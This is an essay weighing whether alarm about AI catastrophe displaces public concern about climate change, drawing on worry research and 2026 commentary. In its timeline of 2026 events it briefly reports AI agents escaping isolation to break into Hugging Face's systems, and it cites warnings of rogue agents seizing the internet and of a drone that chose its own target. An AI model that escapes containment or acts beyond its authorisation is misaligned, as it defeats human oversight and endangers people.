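# Does concern about AI catastrophe crowd out concern about climate change?

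## What crowding out means, and where the idea of a limited pool of worry comes from

Crowding out happens when rising concern about one issue leaves another issue with less concern or fewer resources than it would otherwise have had. Here, the rising concern is fear of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, loss of human control, or mass harm from advanced AI systems. Some people think warnings about such a catastrophe draw worry, news coverage, donations and political effort away from climate change. Others think the two concerns coexist, or that one reinforces the other. The dispute is only about displacement, so people on either side can hold any view about which danger is larger.

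In October 2026, The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper, ran the headline *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI*, and Intelligent Insurer (2026), a trade magazine, ran *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*. The Star described AI as racing "to the forefront of the global conversation", which is a claim about what people talk about. Intelligent Insurer, by contrast, was reporting a ranking of risks from a yearly survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) shows that only the experts moved AI to the top, while the public still put climate change first.

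AI can overtake climate change in a ranking of people's worries without anyone worrying less about the climate. Suppose a person rates their worry about climate change at 8 out of 10 and their worry about AI at 5, and a year later rates them at 8 and 9. AI now ranks first, but the person is as worried about climate change as before. Even if their worry about climate change had risen to 8.5, it would still rank second. Pollsters get a level measure when they have people rate each issue on its own scale, so worry about every issue can rise at once. If they instead have people order the issues or pick three from a list, they get a rank measure, in which one issue can rise only if another falls.

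### Four things that can give way

Worry is how troubled a person says they are by a threat. It is milder and broader than clinical anxiety, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, distinguishes the two. Attention is what people notice, read, search for and talk about. Priority is how high people rank an issue when they have to choose among several. Resources are money, staff, campaigning hours and legislative time.

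Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic without a matching fall in worry about it. Priority can shift through arithmetic alone, as in the example above. A foundation's trustees may be as worried about climate change as ever but still move grants to AI because they think the climate already has plenty of funders. A person can become less worried about the climate while the number of newspaper stories on it and the government's climate budget stay the same.

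They also differ in how scarce they are. A front page holds only a few stories, a ranking has one first place, and nobody can give the same dollar twice. A gain for AI in any of these has to come at the expense of something else, unless the total grows, but that need not be climate change. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries for its *Global Risk Report* (2026) and found that concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply. Inaction on climate change still ranked as the most important of 28 risks, although environmental risks as a group slipped a little. Pandemics and other biological risks fell the most in perceived importance. A person could, in principle, worry more about everything at once, so it takes psychological evidence to show that worry is limited too.

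### From two psychologists to fourteen farmers

The claim that worry is scarce is called the finite pool of worry. It is usually traced to a 1991 article by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who were studying whether people prefer emotional events to come together or apart. They proposed that people have a limited stock of mental and social resources for absorbing losses, and that time renews it. That would explain why someone might rather get two pieces of bad news a week apart than on the same day. Their idea is closely related to the finite pool of worry, but it concerns how people cope with bad events, not whether fear of one threat lowers fear of another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, instead trace the hypothesis to a 1997 chapter by the psychologist Elke Weber, who used it to explain why concern about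 the environment rises and falls.

Writers on climate change came to rely on an observation from Argentina. In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) studied how farmers use seasonal forecasts. In September 2002 they gave members of a farmers' association in the Pampas a planning exercise on paper. Each farmer got maps and descriptions of two pieces of land with six lots apiece, a list of crops previously grown there, and estimates of crop prices, and chose what to plant. The farmers then received a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific climate pattern that tends to bring a very dry spring to this region, and made the same decisions again. In both rounds they rated four worries from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"). The second scenario, including its political conditions, was identical to the first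 apart from the forecast.

| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| The political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |

Worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed. Hansen and colleagues took this as "some evidence" of a finite pool of worry. They added that within each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

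These ratings came from only fourteen farmers, which is weak evidence for a general law. Political worry fell by half a point, which was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. With fourteen people, a correlation as strong as −0.50 would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if no link existed. Hansen and colleagues describe no comparison group that did the exercise twice without a forecast, so it is hard to know whether political worry would have fallen anyway the second time.

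The rest of the table fits the hypothesis even less well. Worry about input prices rose by 1.8 points, twice as much as worry about the climate, and the total of the four ratings rose from 28.9 to 31.3. If the farmers had not yet reached their limit, as a defender of the finite pool could argue, then the limit cannot explain why worry about politics fell. It seems at least as likely that the farmers were comparing their worries, and politics looked a little less pressing next to a drought. The dry year may also have made them think about costs. The worry had little effect on their plans, since most of them kept to the crop rotation that their association recommended.

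In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) set out to explain why global warming frightened so few people. She argued that worry drives people to protect themselves, and that a slow, statistical danger produces little of it. She warned that making the danger more vivid could backfire, since people seem to have "only so much capacity for worry", and more concern about warming might mean less about other risks. Her simplified account of the farmer study includes the rise in climate worry, the fall in political worry and the two correlations, but omits the number of farmers and the jump in worry about prices. She added that Americans' fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to have lowered their concern about the environment and civil liberties, but she cited no figures.

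Weber feared that alarm about the climate might reduce concern about other things. Today's fear is the reverse, that climate change might be the concern that gets displaced, as Argentine politics was in her example. She still considered the question open seventeen years later, when she and six colleagues published *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* stated that no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis existed and used the arrival of COVID-19 to look for some.

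### Attention, spillover and deliberate choice

Sisco and colleagues also tested the finite pool of attention hypothesis, which is that when people pay more attention to one threat, they pay less to others. This is easier to believe than a limit on worry, because time spent reading about one subject can't be spent reading about another. It is also a weaker claim, since someone can go for months without reading about the climate and be just as worried when a pollster asks. Whether a drop in attention matters when worry stays the same depends on its effects, such as whether politicians take silence for indifference.

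In the Argentine exercise, the farmers also rated how much attention they expected to give to four kinds of farm decision. After the forecast, the rating for crop pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4, and the other three stayed the same or rose by a tenth of a point, so no kind of decision lost expected attention when another gained it. These ratings were guesses about future effort, made one after another on a form, so they are weak evidence of how farmers would divide their attention in a busy season.

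The rival to both pools is spillover, in which worry about one threat raises worry about another by affecting people's mood. People who have just read a short press report of a violent death give higher estimates of how common other dangers are, including natural disasters, and the increase is no larger for dangers that resemble the story. If fear of AI works the same way, a frightening article about rogue machines would leave readers a little more worried about floods and heatwaves. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* lists spillover among several competing predictions about how one crisis affects concern about another. It also describes rational prioritisation, in which people under acute threat weigh their risks and decide to tolerate the slower ones for a while.

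Rational prioritisation and a finite pool of worry can look the same in a poll, since concern about the slower danger drops in both cases. But a better argument may change someone's judgement about which danger comes first, while someone who has run out of worry cannot be argued into more, at least for now.

### What a test needs

To find out which of these happens with AI, a researcher needs a rise in concern about AI, a measure of climate concern before and after it, and some way to exclude other causes. The cleanest design is an experiment. The researcher draws lots, shows one group a warning of AI catastrophe and the other group something neutral, and compares how far each group moves:

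effect = (change in climate concern among people who saw the warning) − (change among people who did not)

A negative result means crowding out, and a positive one means spillover. If we substitute politics for climate, the first bracket is −0.5 for the farmers. Nobody measured the second bracket, so the effect is unknown.

An experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about the smallest shift that survey researchers usually discuss. A study with a hundred people that finds no crowding out is therefore very weak evidence against it. Experiments also measure what one text does to a person in a few minutes, whereas the headlines of 2026 went on for weeks.

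After a laboratory experiment, the best test of crowding out is a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Separate samples at two dates can differ simply because different people answered. A single poll is worse, because anxious people may rate every threat high. People who worried more about AI would then also tend to worry more about the climate, even if an increase in one worry reduced the other within each person.

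Even a good panel doesn't rule out other causes. Evensen and colleagues surveyed a British panel in April 2019 and June 2020. The pandemic arrived between the two rounds, but there were also school strikes for the climate, wildfires in Australia and news of melting glaciers. Any of these could have held climate concern up while the pandemic pulled it down. Studies of AI face a similar problem. If climate concern falls in a year when fear of AI grows, the cause could also be wars, prices or a change of government. If climate concern stays level, it might still have risen without AI.

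### Attention to AI catastrophe since 2023

Crowding out is easier to measure when a new worry arises suddenly, because researchers can compare concern before and after a known date. Public attention to AI catastrophe has grown in bursts, the largest in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026.

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
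- In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, put out a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The sentence did not mention climate change.
- In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.
- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute collected signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.
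- In July 2026 AI agents that were supposed to be in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, treats the break-in as a prelude to the alarm that followed.
- In the second week of September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit the industry over fears that laboratories were building machines beyond human control, and the resignation made headlines around the world, according to *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), which SEJ carried. SEJ is the Society of Environmental Journalists, whose members cover the climate. The same week, as Bryant recounts, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. At the weekend the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning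 that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.
- On 30 September 2026 the American magazine The Nation ran Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), a survey of the routes to human extinction.

Many of the articles published that September were sceptical. Bremmer (2026), in *The AI risks being ignored*, argued that the AI risks dominating the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about, and two days later discussed the "wave of AI doomsday rhetoric" in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compared the 10 per cent figure with predictions after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Anyone who measures attention to AI catastrophe by counting articles will count Mueller's as well as Klare's, even though Mueller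 was telling his readers to worry less.

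## The case that alarm about AI takes concern away from climate

The fear that AI would draw concern away from climate change goes back to the first burst of alarm about AI, in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, said its dangers "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. Hinton also said he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, which was "a huge risk too". The worry is that listeners remember only the first part of a statement like this.

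### The argument in Noema

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. All four work on AI, three at universities in Montreal and one as a vice president at Google. Their main concern was AI's present harms, such as mass surveillance and biased decisions, which they thought talk of extinction would push out of view. That claim, the distraction hypothesis, is about harms within AI. But they also thought that ranking extinction so high would probably draw attention away from "more pressing matters outside of AI", and their first example was climate change.

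The argument is that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose between causes. Public attention is also limited, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so discussion tends to gather around one subject. Following each other's cues could make a shift towards AI larger and more sudden than the warnings alone would. But that attention might equally come from climate change, sport or tax policy.

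Richards and colleagues pointed out that people spend little on deflecting asteroids because making that a major priority would take resources from likelier problems such as climate change. This is closer to rational prioritisation than to a finite pool of worry. It implies that AI will take money from work on climate change once the people who control budgets think an AI catastrophe is likely enough, however frightened they are.

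They also thought extinction had an unfair advantage in any such comparison. Suppose people rank dangers by a simple formula:

importance = probability × cost

If extinction is infinitely bad, its importance is infinite at any probability above zero. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then outranks a near-certain disaster that leaves survivors. Richards and colleagues compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God, and rejected both. They worried that a danger so severe in theory would distort funding and regulation anyway. But they also described climate change as "perhaps even existential". For anyone who accepts that description, both dangers have infinite importance, and this reasoning gives no grounds for ranking one above the other.

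From this they predicted that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, by which they meant other harms from AI, but that "the converse is not true". If the same holds for climate, warnings about AI should lower concern about the climate, but warnings about the climate should not change concern about AI. If people instead have a finite pool of worry, any worry can displace any other, so there is no reason to expect that difference. An experiment that tested both directions could distinguish between these two explanations.

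Richards and colleagues objected to ranking extinction from AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They didn't want research on existential risk to stop, and they expected some of it to bring immediate benefits. They didn't measure attention, so their essay offers a hypothesis about the effect on concern for climate but doesn't test it.

### Climate writers in 2026

The fear that AI alarm distracts from climate change became more concrete after the alarm of September 2026. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) asked, "But are we being distracted by a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field?" Prideaux described a monthly gathering of neighbours in an old shed, soon after floods in Nepal and Tibet. A few people there had been calling and emailing Nepal and getting no answer. Others, who probably hadn't heard about the floods, were huddled around a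 phone showing a meme about a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade.

Prideaux traced the meme to misreporting of a 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, who judged that many categories of AI risk carried at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic outcome". The survey defined this as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, none of which is extinction. But the meme may well have come from Evan Hubinger's estimate in September, which was about AI killing all humans and used the same figure and decade.

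Prideaux's complaint about standards of proof doesn't depend on where the meme came from. Prideaux argued that climate scientists spent decades meeting ever higher demands for evidence, while people now accept an apocalyptic-sounding threshold for AI and treat equal or greater harm from the climate as still under debate. Prideaux put climate-related losses at hundreds of billions of dollars already, and deaths from a single cause at 96,893 in one year. Those losses come from thousands of separate events, whereas the survey asked about single ones. Prideaux also accepted that the risk from AI is real.

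Most of the people who voice this fear are essayists and newsletter writers. Prominent campaigners seem to see the situation differently. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, Bill McKibben (2026), who has campaigned on climate for decades, welcomed the September alarm as a possible "opening for common sense across the entire apocalypse front" and hoped that Democrats would take up both causes together. McKibben could be wrong about what will help his campaign, so his view doesn't refute Prideaux, but it does show that people who work on climate don't all share this fear.

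### A disaster people can picture

The story of an AI takeover has villains and an ending. An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes apocalyptic prophecy as moving from a corrupt present through a warning and a time of trials to a climax. Climate change has no single climax. It arrives as floods and heatwaves in different places, and each one soon leaves the news.

Weber gave much the same reason in 2006 for the public's lack of fear about global warming, when few people worried about AI. So climate change's lack of drama can explain weak concern about it even without competition from AI. Vividness causes crowding out only if people give AI attention or worry that they would otherwise have given to the climate. Prideaux's neighbours, for example, might have missed the news from Nepal even without the meme.

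Researchers could test whether alarm about AI takes concern away from climate by giving two groups the same probability of AI catastrophe, one in a story and the other as a dry estimate. If it does, climate concern should fall further in the group that gets the story. Outside the laboratory, a flood that strikes during an AI scare should get less coverage than an equally deadly flood in a quiet month.

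*The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter essay subtitled "Why we panicked about the robots and forgot about the weather", includes evidence against its own subtitle. It reports that 44 per cent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in March 2026, close to the highest figure Gallup has recorded. The writer thought that people's belief that their own actions matter had collapsed instead. Ipsos found that this belief had fallen since 2021 in all 31 countries it surveyed, but that period starts two years before the first burst of alarm about AI.

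### Leaders and funders can champion few causes

Even if people can worry about both AI and climate change, there are only so many speeches and grants to go around. The argument also fits the idea that people take cues from each other. On 9 September 2026 the climate journalist Andy Revkin told readers of his newsletter that "whether your concern is climate change or political change or whatever", they needed to "dig in" on the new warnings about AI. A month later, in *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026), a futurist who works on climate, responded to colleagues who had been asking how he saw the AI crisis. Both audiences heard about AI from someone they normally follow for climate news.

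Advocates can also pay to spread cues that AI is a serious risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Some advocates have since turned to the general public. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, that drew 1.8 million views. Climate groups presumably want to reach the same viewers.

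None of this shows that climate change lost attention or money. Revkin may have written as much about the climate that month as in any other, and donors who never gave to climate groups can't have diverted money from them. If the argument is right, legislators, foundations and journalists who take up AI should cut their climate work by more than similar ones who don't.

The comparison group matters because climate has been getting less political attention for other reasons. Zhao (2026) summarised reporting by E&E News, which found Washington preoccupied with energy costs and election strategy, and even environmental advocates putting less emphasis on climate change. In SEJ's *Mapping the Future of Climate Journalism* (2026), Angela Evans and Andrew McCormick described "climate hushing", in which public conversation about the subject is muted, and reporters who struggle to find support for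 covering it. If politicians with no interest in AI have gone just as quiet about the climate, AI probably isn't the cause.

### Technology companies gain from the talk

Critics of the technology industry also see a commercial motive for the alarm, because an AI that could end the world must be powerful, and that helps companies sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can double as advertising. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry itself had imposed. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, connected this argument to the environment, saying that stories about rogue agents bring press coverage and impress investors, while the environmental damage that the companies do is the greater threat.

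On this view, AI's own energy use would be the first topic to disappear from public discussion. News stories about AI should mention emissions less often in weeks when warnings of extinction are in the headlines, and opposition to data centres should weaken as fear of extinction spreads. Evidence that companies profit from the warnings wouldn't be enough to support this view, because they could profit without climate losing any attention.

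The events of 2026 don't fit this argument very well. McKibben described a "remarkable citizen resistance to data centers" over the year before the September alarm, and thought it had helped create the opening he saw. Also, not everyone in the industry promotes the extinction story. Agüera y Arcas was a Google vice president when he and three others wrote the Noema essay against it.

The writer Naomi Klein describes a different conflict, between building AI and moving off fossil fuels. She told the AI Now Institute in February 2026 that "we can't do both", meaning that the world can't both make the energy transition in time and cover itself in data centres "to summon a digital god". This conflict is easy to confuse with competition for concern, but it would exist even if nobody feared AI. On her account, alarm that slowed the building of AI would help the climate.

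### If AI decides everything, why worry about the climate?

People can also conclude that AI has made climate change irrelevant. Even Vote Climate One, a group founded to win votes for the climate, has published this argument. Its *A runaway AI tech crisis forecasts a grim future for humans* (2026) predicted that superintelligent AI would probably determine humanity's future within five years, well before warming made the planet uninhabitable. The AI might destroy people or save them from the climate crisis. The climate journalist Thomas Schueneman raised the same idea in the title of a podcast episode, "Mutually Assured Distraction: Why Worry About Climate Change When AI Will Get Us First?" (Earthbound's *Thomas Schueneman on Climate Change and AI Risks*).

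How much alarm about AI lowers concern about climate depends on when people expect AI to take over. A warning that puts AI catastrophe five years away should lower climate concern more than one that puts it fifty years away, even if both are equally frightening. Support for distant goals, such as emissions targets for 2050, should fall further than support for flood defences that people need next winter.

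Hope about AI could also take concern away from climate. Heiman (2026), in *Don’t Wait for AI to “Fix” the Climate Crisis*, argued that believing only in AI utopia or human extinction "prevents us from taking action" on today's problems. If she is right, a hopeful article about AI solving the energy problem should reduce climate effort about as much as a warning does, and alarm would be only part of the cause. An experiment to test this would need a group that reads the hopeful article.

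In a milder version of this argument, alarm about AI lowers climate change's rank among threats without making people less concerned about it. A commentator in Independent Australia joked that familiar threats "may not be quite as bad as we thought", because superintelligent AI could be worse, but then warned that climate change was happening faster than some pessimists had expected. Climate change would move down a ranking of the commentator's concerns, but a measure of how concerned they were about it would not fall.

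### Lost time

Prideaux's image of the burning field is also about delay. The climate system has already absorbed heat from decades of emissions, and it will keep warming while people attend to something else. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide humans have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. If distraction delayed every future cut by a year, it would add nearly 0.02°C. A ten-year delay would add nearly 0.2°C, and renewed attention wouldn't remove that warming.

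This explains why displacement would be harmful, but it doesn't make displacement any more likely. The evidence to look for is a climate law or coal plant closure that was delayed because attention moved to AI. A few weeks of lost news coverage would rarely cause such a delay, though several years of lost political effort might.

The main argument for putting AI first is also about time. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, called AI the bigger priority because it is developing faster than laws and institutions can adapt, though he denied that climate should "take a back seat". People who worry about crowding out partly fear that readers will accept his ranking but ignore that qualification.

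### Sceptics who say the alarm has moved

Some people who doubt both dangers make a similar claim, that alarm about AI is replacing alarm about climate change. *Bill Gates quietly retires climate terror as AI takes the throne*, published by the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, presented climate change as a pretext for controlling people's lives and AI as its successor. Mueller argues more carefully that AI is the latest object of an alarmism that persists after each of its predictions fails. He quotes H.G. Wells on the approaching end of "everything we call life", and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was heading for a nuclear war. Mueller's examples are mostly about war, so applying his argument to climate change requires a further inference.

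*AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reported that President Trump called concerns about global warming and about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. Dismissing both dangers doesn't commit him, or anyone else, to the view that concern about one has replaced concern about the other.

The order of events could help distinguish the sceptics' account from crowding out. If alarmists take up AI because fear of climate change has worn off, climate concern should fall first and AI concern rise afterwards. If AI crowds out climate change, climate concern should hold steady until a burst of AI alarm begins, then drop. If the supply of alarm is fixed, the two worries should also add up to about the same total each year, so a year in which both rose would count against that idea.

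## The case that the two concerns coexist, and the case that a shift would be right

People reject the worry about crowding out for two different reasons. Some say alarm about AI takes nothing away from concern about climate change. Others accept that it takes away something, at least attention, and think it should. Evidence that settles one argument may have no bearing on the other. If a survey finds that climate concern has held steady, people who deny displacement can claim support from it, while people who want concern to move to AI may be disappointed.

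### Worries as complements

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks we should normally assume that claims that one concern distracts from another are false. He thinks people often use such claims to make anyone who raises one problem look like an enemy of those who work on another. He argues that learning a new reason to fear something rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller, and may well make them seem larger. He also thinks that measures against one kind of AI harm mostly help with the others or have no effect on them. He allows for exceptions, because politicians can focus on only so much, a fixed budget forces a choice, and critics who see a list of dangers tend to attack the weakest one and ignore the rest.

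Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. In 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He was responding to survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that headlines about extinction didn't reduce people's concern about AI's present harms. Narayanan distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments measured, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He didn't think either had happened. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, AI safety campaigners and AI ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

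Both men were discussing the distraction hypothesis, so they were talking about harms from AI, not climate change. Mowshowitz's point about fear works because the dangers have a common source. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control has a new reason to distrust AI, and may come to distrust the software that screens job applications too. But they have learned nothing about climate change, so the claim that concern spreads from AI to the climate would need separate evidence.

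Narayanan's point about coalitions has a similar limit. Biden's order could cover bias, fraud, privacy and job losses because they all belong in an order about AI. A carbon tax wouldn't fit in such an order, so climate campaigners would usually need a separate bill and hearing. Data centres are the main exception, since people who fear AI and people who want lower emissions can both oppose them. But Mowshowitz thinks arguments about AI ethics made the word "safety" so unwelcome to the Trump administration that people worried about extinction struggled to be heard. Campaigners who link AI to climate change might gain each other's opponents in the same way.

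### Climate writers who took up AI

Several people who have spent decades on the climate now worry about both. In *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Revkin (2026) listed global warming, biodiversity, humane government and avoiding runaway AI, and called each important without ranking them. The British environmentalist Porritt, in *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, put AI "right up there" with the climate crisis and nuclear war. He had been preoccupied with when a fast-moving change becomes irreversible, a question already familiar to people who study the climate. *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) appeared on Resilience, a site run by the Post Carbon Institute, a sustainability non-profit.

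Steffen offered a reason why concern might transfer from one crisis to the other. He suggested that in both, risk escalates out of sight, politicians deny it and stall, and then people suddenly recognise how much has changed. If so, people who have learned to plan for a disrupted climate already have some of the skills they need for AI. One large difference, in his view, is that some people in AI gain from talking up the worst case, whereas no oil company in 1972 boasted that its product would melt the ice caps. In *Rehearsing the Unprecedented*, Steffen (2026) said that by December he was working on scenarios in which 3°C of warming and powerful AI interact.

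The historian Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, used climate change to shame his own side. He accused liberals who accept climate science of treating AI as the right once treated global warming, and wrote that "the deniers are us". He assumed that readers' respect for climate science could make them take AI more seriously. But if he was right about those liberals, years of worry about the climate didn't lead them to worry about AI, which is weak evidence against the idea that concern about one automatically spreads to the other.

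These writers show that one person can hold both worries, but they are a small group who chose to speak up, and climate writers who resent the talk about AI may say nothing. Their working time also seems harder to expand than their concern. Revkin said he had spent "ever more time" on AI, and his newsletter ran three posts about the new warnings in six days. McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, called the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, and also thought the warnings of mass death were a good reason to pull the plug on AI. He called the essay a digression that he wouldn't repeat often, and promised to return to climate and energy soon. His worry about the climate seems undiminished, but his readers got one issue about AI where they would normally have got one about the climate.

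### Sooner, if not bigger

In May 2023, Hinton said that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. His reason, reported in Inquirer Technology's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, was that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change (stop burning carbon, and eventually things will be okay), but he had no equivalent advice for AI. That is a good argument for more research on AI, but not for burning more carbon in the meantime. Fortune nevertheless introduced his message as "Even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to A.I.", before quoting his caveat that the climate is a huge risk too.

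Hopkins made a fuller case based on timing in September 2026. He argued that AI was the sooner danger, without claiming it was the bigger one. Climate change moves at the speed of oceans and ice sheets and can't end civilisation in 2027, he wrote, while people inside AI companies talk of losing control within a year or two. He acknowledged that warming can be measured, whereas AI catastrophe is a forecast made largely by people in the industry, but still concluded that urgency should decide what people attend to now. He thought people could be concerned about both dangers but had limited attention, so he accepted the idea of a finite pool of attention and rejected that of a finite pool of worry.

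This argument compares the dates when the two harms arrive, but the dates by which people must act matter more for deciding what to do this year, and those are closer together. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade. Even so, a two-year delay in cutting emissions would add less than 0.04°C of warming, which many people would accept in return for a real reduction in the risk of extinction. But the dates forecast for AI could slip too, and a two-year shift of attention could easily last ten.

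Hopkins is more persuasive on what attention could achieve. Stopping climate change means getting governments everywhere to cooperate and rebuilding the world's energy system. Slowing AI, he wrote, needs agreement among a few thousand people in about five companies, and three of the industry's leaders had just asked in public for someone to slow them down. So AI, the faster danger, might also be easier to fix. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off that month's alarm, was less sure. He thought agreements between American laboratories had become more likely, but he didn't feel the world was on track to prevent a global race.

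### Neglect and long odds

Others defend a shift on the ground that the response to AI has been too small. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) wrote that the response to climate change, built over forty years, included the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars and compulsory financial disclosures for listed companies in Australia. He considered this inadequate but enormous compared with the response to AI, and called the imbalance an ethical problem. His argument mainly supports doing more about AI risk. It supports moving resources away from climate change only if the total can't grow, or if an extra dollar does more good spent on AI risk than on climate change, which is still short of money.

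The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) went further and asked for more press coverage of AI. Its writer complained that the press had barely noticed a drone in Ukraine that chose its own target and killed three people, because it was covering heatwaves and bans on garden hoses. On this account, climate coverage crowds out AI coverage. The writer wanted "proportion" and denied wanting anyone to stop writing about the climate. The piece appeared on 4 September, and within a week Fortune (2026) described Coxon's warning as the first about AI to go truly mainstream.

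At least one climate campaigner has changed course completely. The campaigner, who wrote Vote Climate One's forecast, had been working on a book about the evolution of technology, but by 2015 saw no point in finishing it because global warming seemed likely to bring down civilisation first. Climate change then took all of the campaigner's energy until April 2025, when AI began to look like the nearer threat. The campaigner gave reasons for both changes, which makes them look much more like rational prioritisation than the result of a limited capacity for worry.

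A shift can also take place within climate work, so climate research as a whole needn't shrink. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* discusses what climate professionals should do if AI dangers arrive before many climate impacts, and whether near-term research then becomes more valuable than long-term research. Someone who concluded that it does might study the next decade's heatwaves instead of the next century's sea level.

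### The climate side's answer

Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics in philosophy and computer science, reply that the danger is too small to justify a shift. They argue that fear of catastrophe depends on companies soon building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. They dispute a paper by Alan Chan, Hinton and others, which predicts that AI systems will do all AI research themselves by 2028. In their view, progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or some new idea, and nobody can give a precise route to the goal. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be minuscule. That goes too far, because an outcome can be fairly likely even when nobody knows the precise route to it.

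They also argue that the race to build such systems could hasten irreversible climate change, because fossil fuels will probably supply most of the extra energy. The effect so far is limited. Hopkins, citing the International Energy Agency, attributed about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions to data centres, rising to perhaps 1 per cent by 2030.

Some defenders of AI argue that superintelligence will make up for AI's carbon emissions by solving the climate crisis. Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, compared this hope to religious fervour, and Hattiangadi and colleagues saw little reason to think such a system would arrive in time.

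Two other writers complain that AI is pushing climate change aside, but they don't blame fear of AI. Their complaints are about what the industry builds and what it leaves out. The energy writer Nelder (2026), in *NN#3*, said that discussion of the American power grid had become "all-AI, all the time" and that nobody talked about decarbonising it any more. He wrote that data centres now get approval without the long planning proceedings in which consumer advocates used to fight utilities over fossil fuels. He wrote this in May, months before the September alarm, and the change he described had taken two years. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, asked why Anthropic's idea of developing AI safely doesn't cover its own effect on the climate.

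### Is the quarrel really about the size of the risks?

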